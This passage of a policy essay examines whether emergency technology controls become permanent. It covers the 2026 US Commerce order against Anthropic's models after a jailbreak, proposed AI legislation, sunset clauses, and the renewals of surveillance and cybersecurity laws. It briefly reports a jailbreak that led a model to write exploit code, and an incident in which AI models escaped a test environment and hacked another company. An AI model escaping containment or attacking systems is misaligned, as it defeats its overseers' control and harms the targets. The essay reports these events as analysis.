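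Relief may be harder to end than a control in one respect. Exporters are free of an export control the day after it expires, but when a ban on making rules expires, there are still no rules, and the FAA expects to need years to write them. The spaceflight companies could therefore let the ban lapse, carry on as before and ask Congress to restore it while the agency was still drafting. This advantage is smaller when the relief is an exemption from an existing rule, as in Europe, where the ordinary privacy law applied again as soon as the exemption ended.

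## Frontier AI controls in 2026 and who gains from keeping them

The argument's last premise is that rules on frontier AI share the conditions that made older controls permanent. Some American measures of 2026 resemble the controls that lasted, because they have no end date or because one official can keep them in force. But the companies subject to them have mostly asked for less control, as exporters did for decades, and the strictest measure of the year lasted only 18 days.

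### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

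The government learned of this, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the law firm that later represented a customer suing over the order. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

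Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. He cited a section of the export regulations about military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, although his order covered foreigners of every nationality. He also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department set "interim controls" on emerging technologies.

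The Act (U.S. Code, *Title 50*) gives this kind of letter as its example of an interim control. Officials must allow public comment as part of identifying an emerging technology, and the department must report to Congress every 180 days. But the section sets no deadline for ending an interim control or replacing it with a regulation, so without further action the order would have stayed in force. The department also has a control that expires automatically, the one-year holding classification it had used for satellite imagery software. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that officials could use that category for AI models.

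The department's claim to this power was also doubtful. Using a model over the internet does not give the user a copy of it. According to Mayer Brown, the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that it does not already have it.

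The government's best reply is probably that a foreign user could get much of the technology through distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because an engineer can also laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the department does not treat showing a foreigner that version as an export.

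Anthropic disputed the danger too. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same day, objected that Lutnick's letter gave no details and that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter to Lutnick that weekend, according to the Miami Herald, and Spencer Fane says they called the threat overstated. After testing Fable's safeguards, the department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that they were extremely strong, although its judgement partly reflected improvements Anthropic made after the order.

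### How the order ended

On 18 June two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions, reproduced in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked for the evidence, whether officials had followed the public comment process, what would have to happen for the order to end, and who would decide.

Five days later Legion LegalTech, a small California company that makes software for lawyers, sued to overturn the order. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* that Legion's developers include Canadians working from Canada, who could no longer do their jobs. Legion had no product competing with Anthropic's. Unlike the users in Olson's account, it had a great deal to lose if, as it claimed, the order threatened its whole business.

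On 26 June Lutnick let a list of organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, and he also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The remaining requirements, like those in the first letter, were to last "until further notice" (the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*).

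Four days later he withdrew the order completely. Legion then dropped its case, as its lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. So no court ruled on whether the department may treat access to a model as an export, and the department could try it again.

It is hard to tell what ended the order. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the technology would be diverted (Miller). Anthropic had meanwhile made promises about future models and trained an extra filter, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. The House members, the security experts and Legion had all objected by then, but none of them could offer the government anything in return.

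The order may also have been partly political. Egan mentions speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. If so, when the order began and ended depended on relations between the administration and one company, and neither incumbents' lobbying nor the danger would explain much about it.

### What remained afterwards

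Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity (DW). The department could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke these commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for reimposing it and promised no hearing or appeal.

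Anthropic published a longer list of undertakings of its own. It promised:

- to give the government early access to models that advance national security capabilities, and to their safeguards;
- to notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks and misuse;
- to set aside staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic's promises could easily outlast the order because they cover the successors to the two named models. A licence requirement for those two models alone would have mattered less with each new release.

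Still, early access began before Lutnick's order. Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed in May to let CAISI test their models before release, joining OpenAI and Anthropic (Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026)). Anthropic describes nearly two years of such work. On 2 June President Trump also signed an order for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to their strongest models. Most of these arrangements would therefore exist even if Lutnick had never written to Anthropic. Lutnick's June order plausibly added a threat, because every developer now knows that the department is willing to stop a model after release.

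OpenAI's experience the same month is similarly ambiguous. At officials' request, it released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. According to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick during those weeks, and Anthropic's experience was very likely on their minds.

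By August the government and the companies had made these practices a general arrangement. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed at the White House to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The administration did not plan to publish it, so outsiders would not know which models it covered or which "trusted partners" had early access. In September a group of advocates asked the president to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

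A separate accord between the White House and the developers followed that autumn, and on 3 December they set deadlines for it. Six companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. The accord is not binding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

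None of this is a legal restriction, so it does not count as an emergency technology control. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the June executive order does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. Spencer Fane argues that the threat of another letter makes the voluntary system compulsory in practice. That may be true for Anthropic, which has received a specific written threat, but it is less clear for companies that agreed to testing before June.

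### Measures still in force

Two national emergencies give the president continuing powers over AI-related technology. One, declared in 2019, concerns foreign communications technology that Americans buy or use. Trump's May notice, *Continuation of the National Emergency* (Federal Register, 2026), extends it for another year on the grounds that foreign suppliers could still exploit weaknesses in the supply chain. The essay in the Harvard Law Review concludes that this emergency would have been a poor basis for action against Fable and Mythos because it was aimed at imports.

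The 2023 emergency concerns American investment that might help countries such as China develop sensitive technologies. *Continuation of the National Emergency*, an August notice in the Federal Register, extends it to August 2027, citing both American money and the practical help that often comes with it.

The measure most like the older export controls is an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been renting advanced American chips in data centres outside China, which let them train models without importing hardware. The department seems to avoid some of the legal doubt about remote access by attaching the licence to the chips. As an interim final rule, the measure has no end date.

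China adopted a stopgap of its own in October, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of those technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. The news site AsiaOne reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not letting foreigners use them through a website or programming interface. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had restricted that kind of use.

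### Proposals in Congress

The most detailed proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, who would have to report on each new model and publish how they assess and limit the risk of catastrophe, which the draft defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

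The draft would also stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models, though not how people use them. Trahan's office named the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the federal law would replace. The Cato Institute notes that preemption, the reporting duties, the audits and CAISI's new legal basis would all end after three years unless Congress renewed them.

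The 2025 proposal to ban state AI laws was much broader and would have lasted ten years. The House passed it as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Attaching a measure to a larger bill had worked in the American relief cases but failed here, probably because the ban had strong opponents in both parties and the budget bill could easily pass without it.

In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI models to include a way to shut them down. The bill followed an incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, and a company that refused would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under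 new bipartisan bill* (2026) mentions no end date for this power. Without one, the power would be permanent from the start, even if each shutdown were brief.

In mid-September no AI safety bill had enough support to advance. President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson thought AI companies could regulate themselves (Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026)).

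### Who would gain and who would lose

| Measure | Time limit | Likely gainers | Likely losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order to Anthropic | None, but withdrawn after 18 days | Rival developers, briefly | Anthropic and its customers |
| Early government access | None | Trusted partners, large developers | Small labs, users who wait longer |
| 2019 communications emergency | One year, renewable by notice | American suppliers | Foreign suppliers and their customers |
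| 2023 sensitive technology emergency | One year, renewable by notice | American rivals of Chinese firms | American investors, Chinese firms |
| November 2026 chip rule | None | American model developers | Chip makers, data centres with Chinese customers |
| China's advance registration | Until a final list takes effect | Foreign rivals of Chinese developers | Chinese developers deploying models abroad |
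| Draft Great American AI Act | Three years for most provisions | Licensed auditors, developers facing several state laws | Developers just above the revenue threshold, states |
| 2025 ban on state AI laws | Ten years, rejected | Developers | States |
| Shutdown-order bill | None reported | Nobody obvious | Developers it covers and their customers |

These are mostly guesses about who would gain, and firms may see their interests differently. The chip rule is the clearest case of a rent, because it restricts Chinese competitors and places little burden on American developers. But it also hurts companies that are able to oppose it, such as chip makers with large sales to the affected data centres, and they have as much reason to lobby as any beneficiary.

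The auditors are the best example of a group that a control would create. Under the draft Act, large developers would have to hire a federally licensed auditor to audit them twice a year, starting a year after the law passed. An auditor could complete four or five rounds for each client before the provisions expired. By then it would have trained staff, built secure systems for reading confidential files and obtained a licence that kept others out. When the provisions expired, it would also lose the law's protection from most lawsuits. Like the firms in Coate and Morris's model, it would have adapted to the policy and would want it renewed.

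The Cato Institute worries that the licensing system could lead to regulatory capture, but it also sees independent auditors as protection against a government that uses unfounded safety claims to block the models of companies it dislikes. That is a serious argument after June, so auditors who lobbied for renewal could be defending both their income and a useful safeguard.

Large developers would gain less from the draft than is usually claimed, because small ones would be exempt. If compliance cost each covered developer $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.05% for one earning $20 billion, while a start-up earning $100 million would pay nothing. The largest developers would have an advantage over companies just past the threshold but not over start-ups, at least until those grew past it.

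Developers would probably value preemption more, and one that disliked the audits might still lobby to renew the whole package to avoid facing the state laws again.

Trusted partners are easier to overlook as beneficiaries. A cybersecurity company that can use the strongest model weeks before its competitors has a reason to defend the controls, and it pays none of the developer's costs. The advantage is limited because the government's early access to a model would last up to 30 days. Government controls are also not the only source of the advantage, since Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to selected partners before Lutnick intervened and kept doing so afterwards.

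### What the companies asked for

The best-documented lobbying success of the year weakened a measure. An earlier version of the June executive order would have given the government 90 days to review a model before release. The final version allowed 30, which Politico called the AI industry's latest victory against heavier oversight (Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026)). Lobbying filings would add little to this account because they report a company's total quarterly spending without breaking it down by issue.

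OpenAI accepted the limited release of GPT-5.6 and objected to it in the same announcement. It wrote that this kind of government access should not become the "long-term default", since it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, and Altman told employees much the same. OpenAI called the arrangement short-term but had no legal means of ending it. Smaller labs objected to the August framework because they could not see the rules that the large companies had agreed to.

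Anthropic's position is harder to classify. On 12 June it opposed the order but supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. On 30 June it asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. Anthropic had just made promises that its rivals had not, and it may have wanted a general rule to put them under the same burden. This is a simpler explanation than the one the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory might suggest, that Anthropic wanted rules its smaller rivals could not afford.

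This case shows the mechanism more clearly than any of the older ones. A government imposes an emergency control on one company, and that company then asks for a permanent rule covering everyone. The company would be lobbying for a lasting control without ever having profited from the temporary one. If Congress passed a permanent rule, the June order might be part of the cause, but we should not give it too much weight, because Anthropic says it already favored such a rule before the order.

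The company also had reasons unrelated to regulation to get along with the administration. It relied on federal contracts and had filed to go public after investors valued it at $965 billion in May. Fortune (2026) notes that the risk of the government turning off the company's models could have hurt the offering. Its cooperation is therefore weak evidence of whether it liked the terms.

Large developers could gain more from shaping standards than from keeping any particular order. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily it can be found. Anthropic is also setting up a team to monitor reports day and night. If officials adopted a standard that assumed such a team,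 a small developer would find it expensive to meet, much as in Salop and Scheffman's example.

The standard also addresses a real problem. In June there was no agreed way to decide whether the Amazon finding was serious, and the result was a worldwide shutdown over a technique that Anthropic says weaker models could match. Anthropic has invited other companies to join, which weakens the suspicion but does not remove it, since whoever writes the first draft usually has the most influence.

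Amazon's part in the June order looks suspicious too, because it develops AI models and its researchers produced the report that led to the shutdown. But Amazon also sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business and lost sales when they went offline, so if it had wanted to hurt a rival, it would probably have preferred one whose models it did not resell. The administration said Lutnick acted because Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns.

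### How far the older cases apply

Export controls are the closest precedent for frontier AI controls. In both cases, officials are the main supporters, most of the restricted companies are sellers who want fewer restrictions, and Congress has struggled to agree on a permanent law. Export licensing lasted anyway, so frontier AI controls could too, and lobbying alone would not explain why.

Secrecy makes it difficult to test whether temporary AI controls become permanent. Egan reports that Commerce has regularly sent "is informed" letters to chip companies and that these often precede broader public restrictions. The government does not publish the letters. We know about Anthropic's because the company announced it and Bloomberg obtained a copy. Other letters may have lasted for years or ended within weeks, and nobody outside the government and the recipients can count them.

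The pace of AI also weakens the comparison. A dye works or a radio station could profit from the same rule for a decade, but an AI model can lose its lead within months. A restriction that names particular models or sets a fixed threshold will therefore soon cover the wrong things, as the limits on fast computers did. Firms have less reason to defend such a rule, and officials must keep updating it. The exceptions are rules that apply to each new release, such as early access to models or a requirement to use licensed auditors.

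Developers are also much less united than the dye makers were. American model developers may like the chip rule while chip makers oppose it. Cloud companies have reason to fight any precedent that treats remote use as an export, which Mayer Brown warns could reach many of their products. Some of the largest firms belong to more than one of these groups and may not have a single view on whether a control should stay.

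The AI controls of 2026 most resemble the older cases in how few people make the decisions. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and most of the arrangements depend on him or the Commerce Secretary. A developer that wants a review shortened, a partner added to the list or a rival examined more closely needs to persuade only one or two people, as Vail did with Burleson. Because the review framework is unpublished, outsiders would struggle to learn whether the developer had succeeded.

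## Sunset clauses and what happens at the renewal date

Most of the AI measures of 2026 have no end date, but most provisions of the draft Great American AI Act would expire after three years. Whether they stay temporary would depend on what Congress does then.

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature votes to extend it. A review clause is weaker because it only requires someone to study the law by a certain date, and the law stays in force even if the study is late or ignored. The yearly continuation of a national emergency is also weaker, because the president who holds the powers decides whether to keep them. Under a sunset clause, legislators decide, and by then they may not be the same ones who passed the law.

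Reviews on their own have a mixed record. Frazier reports in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* that nine US agencies analysed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. A later study found that 22 agencies revised, clarified or removed text after 90% of their reviews, though an agency can clarify a rule without giving up any power.

### Who has to win the vote

Opponents of a permanent law have to pass a repeal through both houses of Congress and get the president to sign it. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to get past a filibuster. A sunset clause makes the law's supporters go through the same process to keep it in force.

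Suppose the House and the president will accept whatever the Senate passes.

| Senators who want to keep the control | If the control is permanent | If the control is about to expire |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | It stays | It stays |
| 55 | It stays | It ends |
| 45 | It stays | It ends |
| 35 | It ends | It ends |

The end date changes the outcome whenever neither side has 60 votes. In the second row, the control ends although 55 senators want it, so a majority isn't always enough to renew a control. The chemical plant rules lapsed despite even broader support. Putting a renewal into a spending bill, as Congress did with several of the relief measures, reverses much of the effect.

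The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in 2007 that temporary laws are a good response to newly recognised risks, because Congress knows least about a new danger when it first acts and an end date makes it decide again with more information. Sofia Ranchordás, who has compared sunset clauses in Europe and the United States, makes a similar case for new technologies. But she thinks legislators often use an end date to win votes for a disputed bill and then neglect the evaluation that would justify the end date. Frazier makes the same complaint and adds that an evaluation may leave out critical information.

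### How long a renewable control lasts

Suppose a control runs for a term of *T* years and has the same chance *p* of being renewed each time. It lasts the first term for certain, a second with probability *p*, a third with probability *p*², and so on. Its expected life is *T*(1 + *p* + *p*² + …), which equals *T*/(1 − *p*). For a three-year control:

| Chance of each renewal | Expected life | Chance that it ends within ten years |
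|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 years | 88% |
| 90% | 30 years | 27% |
| 97% | 100 years | 9% |

Small changes in the chance of renewal matter most when that chance is already high. For a three-year control, going from 50% to 90% adds 24 years to its average life, while going from 90% to 97% adds 70. A short term therefore offers little protection if renewal is almost automatic. A control that must be renewed every year, with a 98% chance each time, lasts 50 years on average, compared with 30 years for a three-year control with a 90% chance.

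The expected life is an average, so a few very old controls pull it up. At a 90% renewal rate, about half of three-year controls have lapsed after 21 years, although the average life is 30 years. The formula also treats every lapse as final. For a law like the Defense Production Act, which Congress has revived after its lapses, a quick revival should count as a renewal.

In practice *p* tends to rise as renewals become routine. Firms adapt to the control, as in Coate and Morris's model, and the agency hires people to run it. Legislators who voted for it last time have that vote to defend. Renewal also takes less work, until it only requires changing a date in the law.

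But the average renewal rate would rise with age even if no individual control became more likely to be renewed. Suppose Congress adopts 100 controls, half with a 50% chance of passing each renewal and half with a 97% chance. About 74% pass at the first renewal date. The weaker controls expire faster, so 81% of those left pass at the second, 87% at the third and 91% at the fourth. A high renewal rate among old controls therefore doesn't show that each renewal strengthened them. To test that, we would have to follow the same control and see whether its votes became easier while the danger stayed the same.

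### The bulk-records power

The best American example of an end date that forced a change is the one on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the September 11 attacks. Section 215 made it easier for the government to obtain business records for terrorism investigations with an order from a secret court. From 2006 the court let the National Security Agency (NSA) use it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, showing who called whom and for how long.

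Section 215 was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress renewed it several times. Those early renewals did little to limit the phone programme because the public, and many members of Congress, did not know about it. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed it in June 2013, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 did not authorise the programme.

The power was due to expire a few weeks after that ruling. The House had passed a bill to end bulk collection, but Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, wanted to extend the old law unchanged and could not get the votes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Amendments to FISA Expiring on December 15 2019*, the power lapsed for one day before Congress enacted the USA FREEDOM Act, which set new limits and extended it to December 2019. Because Section 215 was due to expire, McConnell could not keep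 it unchanged simply by refusing to hold a vote, as he could have if it had been permanent. Without Snowden's disclosures, though, Congress would probably have renewed it easily again.

In late 2019 Congress extended the power again, along with two other surveillance provisions, to 15 March 2020 (Congressional Research Service (2020)). The House passed a three-year extension that March. The digital-rights group EFF complains that it did so without committee markup or floor amendments. The Senate later passed a different version, President Trump threatened a veto, and the two houses never agreed on a text. The administration had asked Congress to make the power permanent even though the NSA had already stopped running the smaller phone-records programme that replaced bulk collection.

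No industry depended on Section 215, so its expiry is consistent with the lobbying explanation. But no industry seems to depend on the export-control emergency either, and presidents have continued it since 2001. Unlike the emergency, Section 215 could be renewed only if both houses of Congress agreed.

A lapse may not stop much surveillance at first. Section 215 continued to apply to investigations that had begun before the deadline, and to offences that might have taken place before it. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American providers, lapsed on 12 June 2026 for the first time since Congress created it in 2008. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) explains that a court had already approved the surveillance until March 2027, and that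 this approval remains valid after the statute lapses.

That lapse had little to do with whether the surveillance was useful. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on it (Michigan Public, 2026). Democrats opposed an extension after the president chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies (CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026)). In November intelligence officials asked Congress to restore the law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that members still disagreed about whether to put it in the annual defence bill and whether officials should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages. So far the lapse has put pressure on Congress but has not stopped the collection.

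### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

Unlike Section 215, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Congress passed with a ten-year term, is a law that companies badly want renewed. It protects them from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats with each other or the government, but requires them to remove personal details.

| Date | What happened | New end date |
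|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The Act expired | |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress revived it in the law that reopened the government | 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | The Act expired again | |
| 3 February 2026 | A spending law revived it retroactively | 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | A stopgap funding law extended it | 11 December 2026 |

Congress did not use these renewals to reconsider the Act. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* notes that the February law only updated the date. Yet the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) points out gaps in the Act, which doesn't specifically address artificial intelligence or explicitly cover the industrial control systems that run pipelines and dams.

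Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee and also blocked the chemical plant rules in 2023, is holding up the long extension. He will accept it only with an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His Democratic counterpart, Gary Peters, has two bills that would extend the Act through fiscal 2035, and a House committee unanimously approved a third (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)). The administration's cyber officials also want a simple extension.

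On 1 November, 35 business groups, led by the Business Roundtable, asked defence bill negotiators to extend the information sharing law for ten years. They argued that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws at machine speed, so defenders have to share information faster. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the bill includes the extension and the Senate version does not.

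On 5 December the Act therefore had six days left. Another short extension is the most likely outcome, since all three so far have been part of spending laws. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes a senator who expects the next stopgap spending law to run until February or March.

The companies, the administration and most of Congress agree on renewal, but a year of lobbying has produced only extensions of about eleven weeks, eight months and ten weeks. If incumbents' wishes decided renewals, the companies would have won their ten-year extension in 2025. Their lobbying has probably still helped to prevent a long lapse, because somebody has to remind Congress to include the Act each time.

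The harm from the short extensions is hard to see. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. He wants a medium-term extension to give Congress time to update the Act for AI.

### How common end dates are

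Most restrictions on information technology have no end date, unlike the surveillance and cybersecurity laws that get attention because they keep expiring. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) examined 409 laws, proposals and policies from around the world on false or harmful online information. Governments adopted or proposed 11 of them in 2016 and 71 in 2025. The paper found that sunset clauses and mandatory legislative reviews were uncommon except in measures adopted in response to COVID-19.

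They count 282 measures still in force and 34 that governments repealed or withdrew, or that courts struck down. Temporary pandemic measures make up a substantial part of the 34. Courts ended some of the others. Mongolia's constitutional court, for example, invalidated a criminal provision on false information in November 2025. The ended pandemic measures are modest evidence that end dates work when everybody can see that the emergency is over, but we cannot estimate *p* without knowing how many dated measures governments extended instead.

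### The objection that expiry invites lobbying

Rebecca Kysar, a legal scholar who studies taxation, has made the main case against sunset clauses. She argues that every expiry date gives the firms that benefit from a law a reason to hire lobbyists and contribute to campaigns, and gives politicians a reason to keep the law temporary so that those firms keep giving. Her evidence comes largely from American tax breaks. The tax credit for research spending began as a temporary measure in 1981, and Congress renewed it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015.

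The reply is that firms also pay for permanent laws, and perhaps pay more at once. In the earlier example, a control worth $50 million a year to a firm was worth $500 million if it lasted forever and about $124 million if it lasted three years. The firm should therefore be willing to spend up to four times as much on the permanent version. If it instead paid the full $124 million every three years forever, those payments would also be worth $500 million today, so in theory politicians collect the same amount either way.

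This is too simple, because no Congress can promise that a later one will leave a "permanent" law alone, so firms will pay less than $500 million for it. Politicians may collect more in total by threatening an expiry every three years. But regular expiry also gives opponents a chance to fight, which they may never get under a permanent law. I expect Kysar's objection to hold where only the winners are organised, as with a tax credit few voters have heard of, and to be much weaker where customers or rivals have their own lobbyists.

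Colorado passed the first general sunset law in the United States in 1976, and about three dozen states had followed by the early 1980s. These laws required legislators to review agencies, including occupational licensing boards, and to close those they did not renew. Around a dozen states had repealed or suspended the reviews by 1990, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few important agencies. The economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons later found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. This is roughly what Olson would have predicted, because licensed workers are organised and their customers mostly aren't. Some of the boards may also have been worth keeping.

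### Three years for AI rules

The Cato Institute considers the three-year limits perhaps its greatest concern about the draft Great American AI Act, though it might be expected to favor end dates. It fears that the government would build a complex system that would then wind down in three years because of "volatile political winds", whether or not it was working.

Cato thinks the chance of renewal, *p*, may be too low, while people who fear that temporary controls become permanent think it will be too high. If *p* were 50%, the new system would have an even chance of disappearing at its first deadline, and Cato would be right to worry. At 97%, the three-year limit would hardly matter.

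There are reasons to expect something in between. Developers would lobby to keep the draft's ban on state rules for AI development, and auditors would lobby to keep the audits. But the states would lobby against the ban, and one senator with an unrelated demand can hold up a renewal for a year or more, as Paul has shown. A law passed in 2027 would expire in 2030, under a new president. Since the provisions would expire together, a failure to agree on one could cause them all to lapse.

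A lapse would damage some parts of the law more than others. The state laws would probably come back into force, because federal preemption suspends a state law without repealing it. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, already operates without a statute and could continue if Congress kept funding it, though probably not at the $100 million a year in the draft. The audits would be damaged most, because auditors would lose their legal right to see developers' confidential records and developers might stop hiring them.

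Three years is also too short to learn much, and Gersen's argument for temporary laws depends on lawmakers having better information when they consider renewal. The audits would not start until the second year, so if Congress began work on renewal a year before the deadline, it would have two or three rounds of audits to judge by.

The case for a short term is that a threshold or definition written in 2026 may make no sense by 2029, and the end date would force Congress to revisit it. But the cybersecurity Act suggests that Congress might change only the end date, even when everyone agrees that the definitions are outdated. Congress can also amend a law before it expires.

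Frazier warns that an unclear sunset leaves companies guessing about how far to adjust their operations. This uncertainty is a real problem, but by Coate and Morris's logic it also has an advantage. An auditor that doubts the law will be renewed will invest less in the work, which makes the audits worse but also weakens the lobby for renewal.

The draft is also inconsistent about uncertainty. It would extend the cybersecurity Act to 2035, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports, so companies would have about nine years of the liability protection they asked for and three years of audits they would have to pay for. Congress may have good reasons for the difference, since it has ten years' experience with the cybersecurity law and none with licensed AI auditors. Still, if the aim is to test new rules before making them last, five years would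 be a better first term than three. Congress would have about six rounds of audits before it had to start on a renewal, and if each renewal had a 50% chance of passing, the system would last ten years on average instead of six.

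## Safeguards beyond an expiry date, applied to a frontier AI licence

An expiry date does little if renewal is a formality. Other safeguards can make renewal harder, improve the information it is based on, or give fewer people a reason to want it. They address different causes of entrenchment, so a rule aimed at lobbying will do little about a control that officials renew because they fear blame.

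### Who decides on a renewal

Renewals tend to get easier each time. In 2004 the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, writing about terrorism, proposed a way to make them harder. Under his plan, the executive could use emergency powers alone for one week, or for two if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority of legislators could then extend them for two or three months. The next two months would need 60% of the vote, the two months after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. After about seven months, a little over a fifth of the legislators could end the emergency by refusing to extend it.

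Ackerman expected this to change behaviour early on. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes has reason to use the powers with restraint, and a legislator who has voted for the emergency twice can oppose it the third time without looking weak. He also wanted opposition parties to hold a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, and those committees to have full access to government documents.

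Requiring a larger majority for each renewal works best against controls that are already disputed. The Senate extended the dye embargo in August 1921 with 64% of the vote, which would have met Ackerman's 60% step but not the 70% one. The requirement can have no effect when a renewal is part of a larger bill. The stopgap funding law that extended the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in September 2026 won 94% of the votes cast in the Senate and 89% in the House. An 80% rule would have made no difference unless it also required a separate vote on the Act.

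The plan also assumes that the danger will fade. If it grows, the rule gives a minority more power to end the control just as the control becomes more necessary. One senator has already held up the cybersecurity Act for about a year over an unrelated demand, and a higher vote threshold would give more members the same opportunity. Ackerman wanted the percentages in a constitution. They would be weaker in an ordinary US statute, because a later Congress could pass a new law without them.

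A different approach is to take the decision away from the officials who imposed the control, since they have reasons of their own to keep it. Similarly, the Roman Republic's consuls could appoint a dictator in an emergency but could not appoint themselves, and no dictator could serve more than six months.

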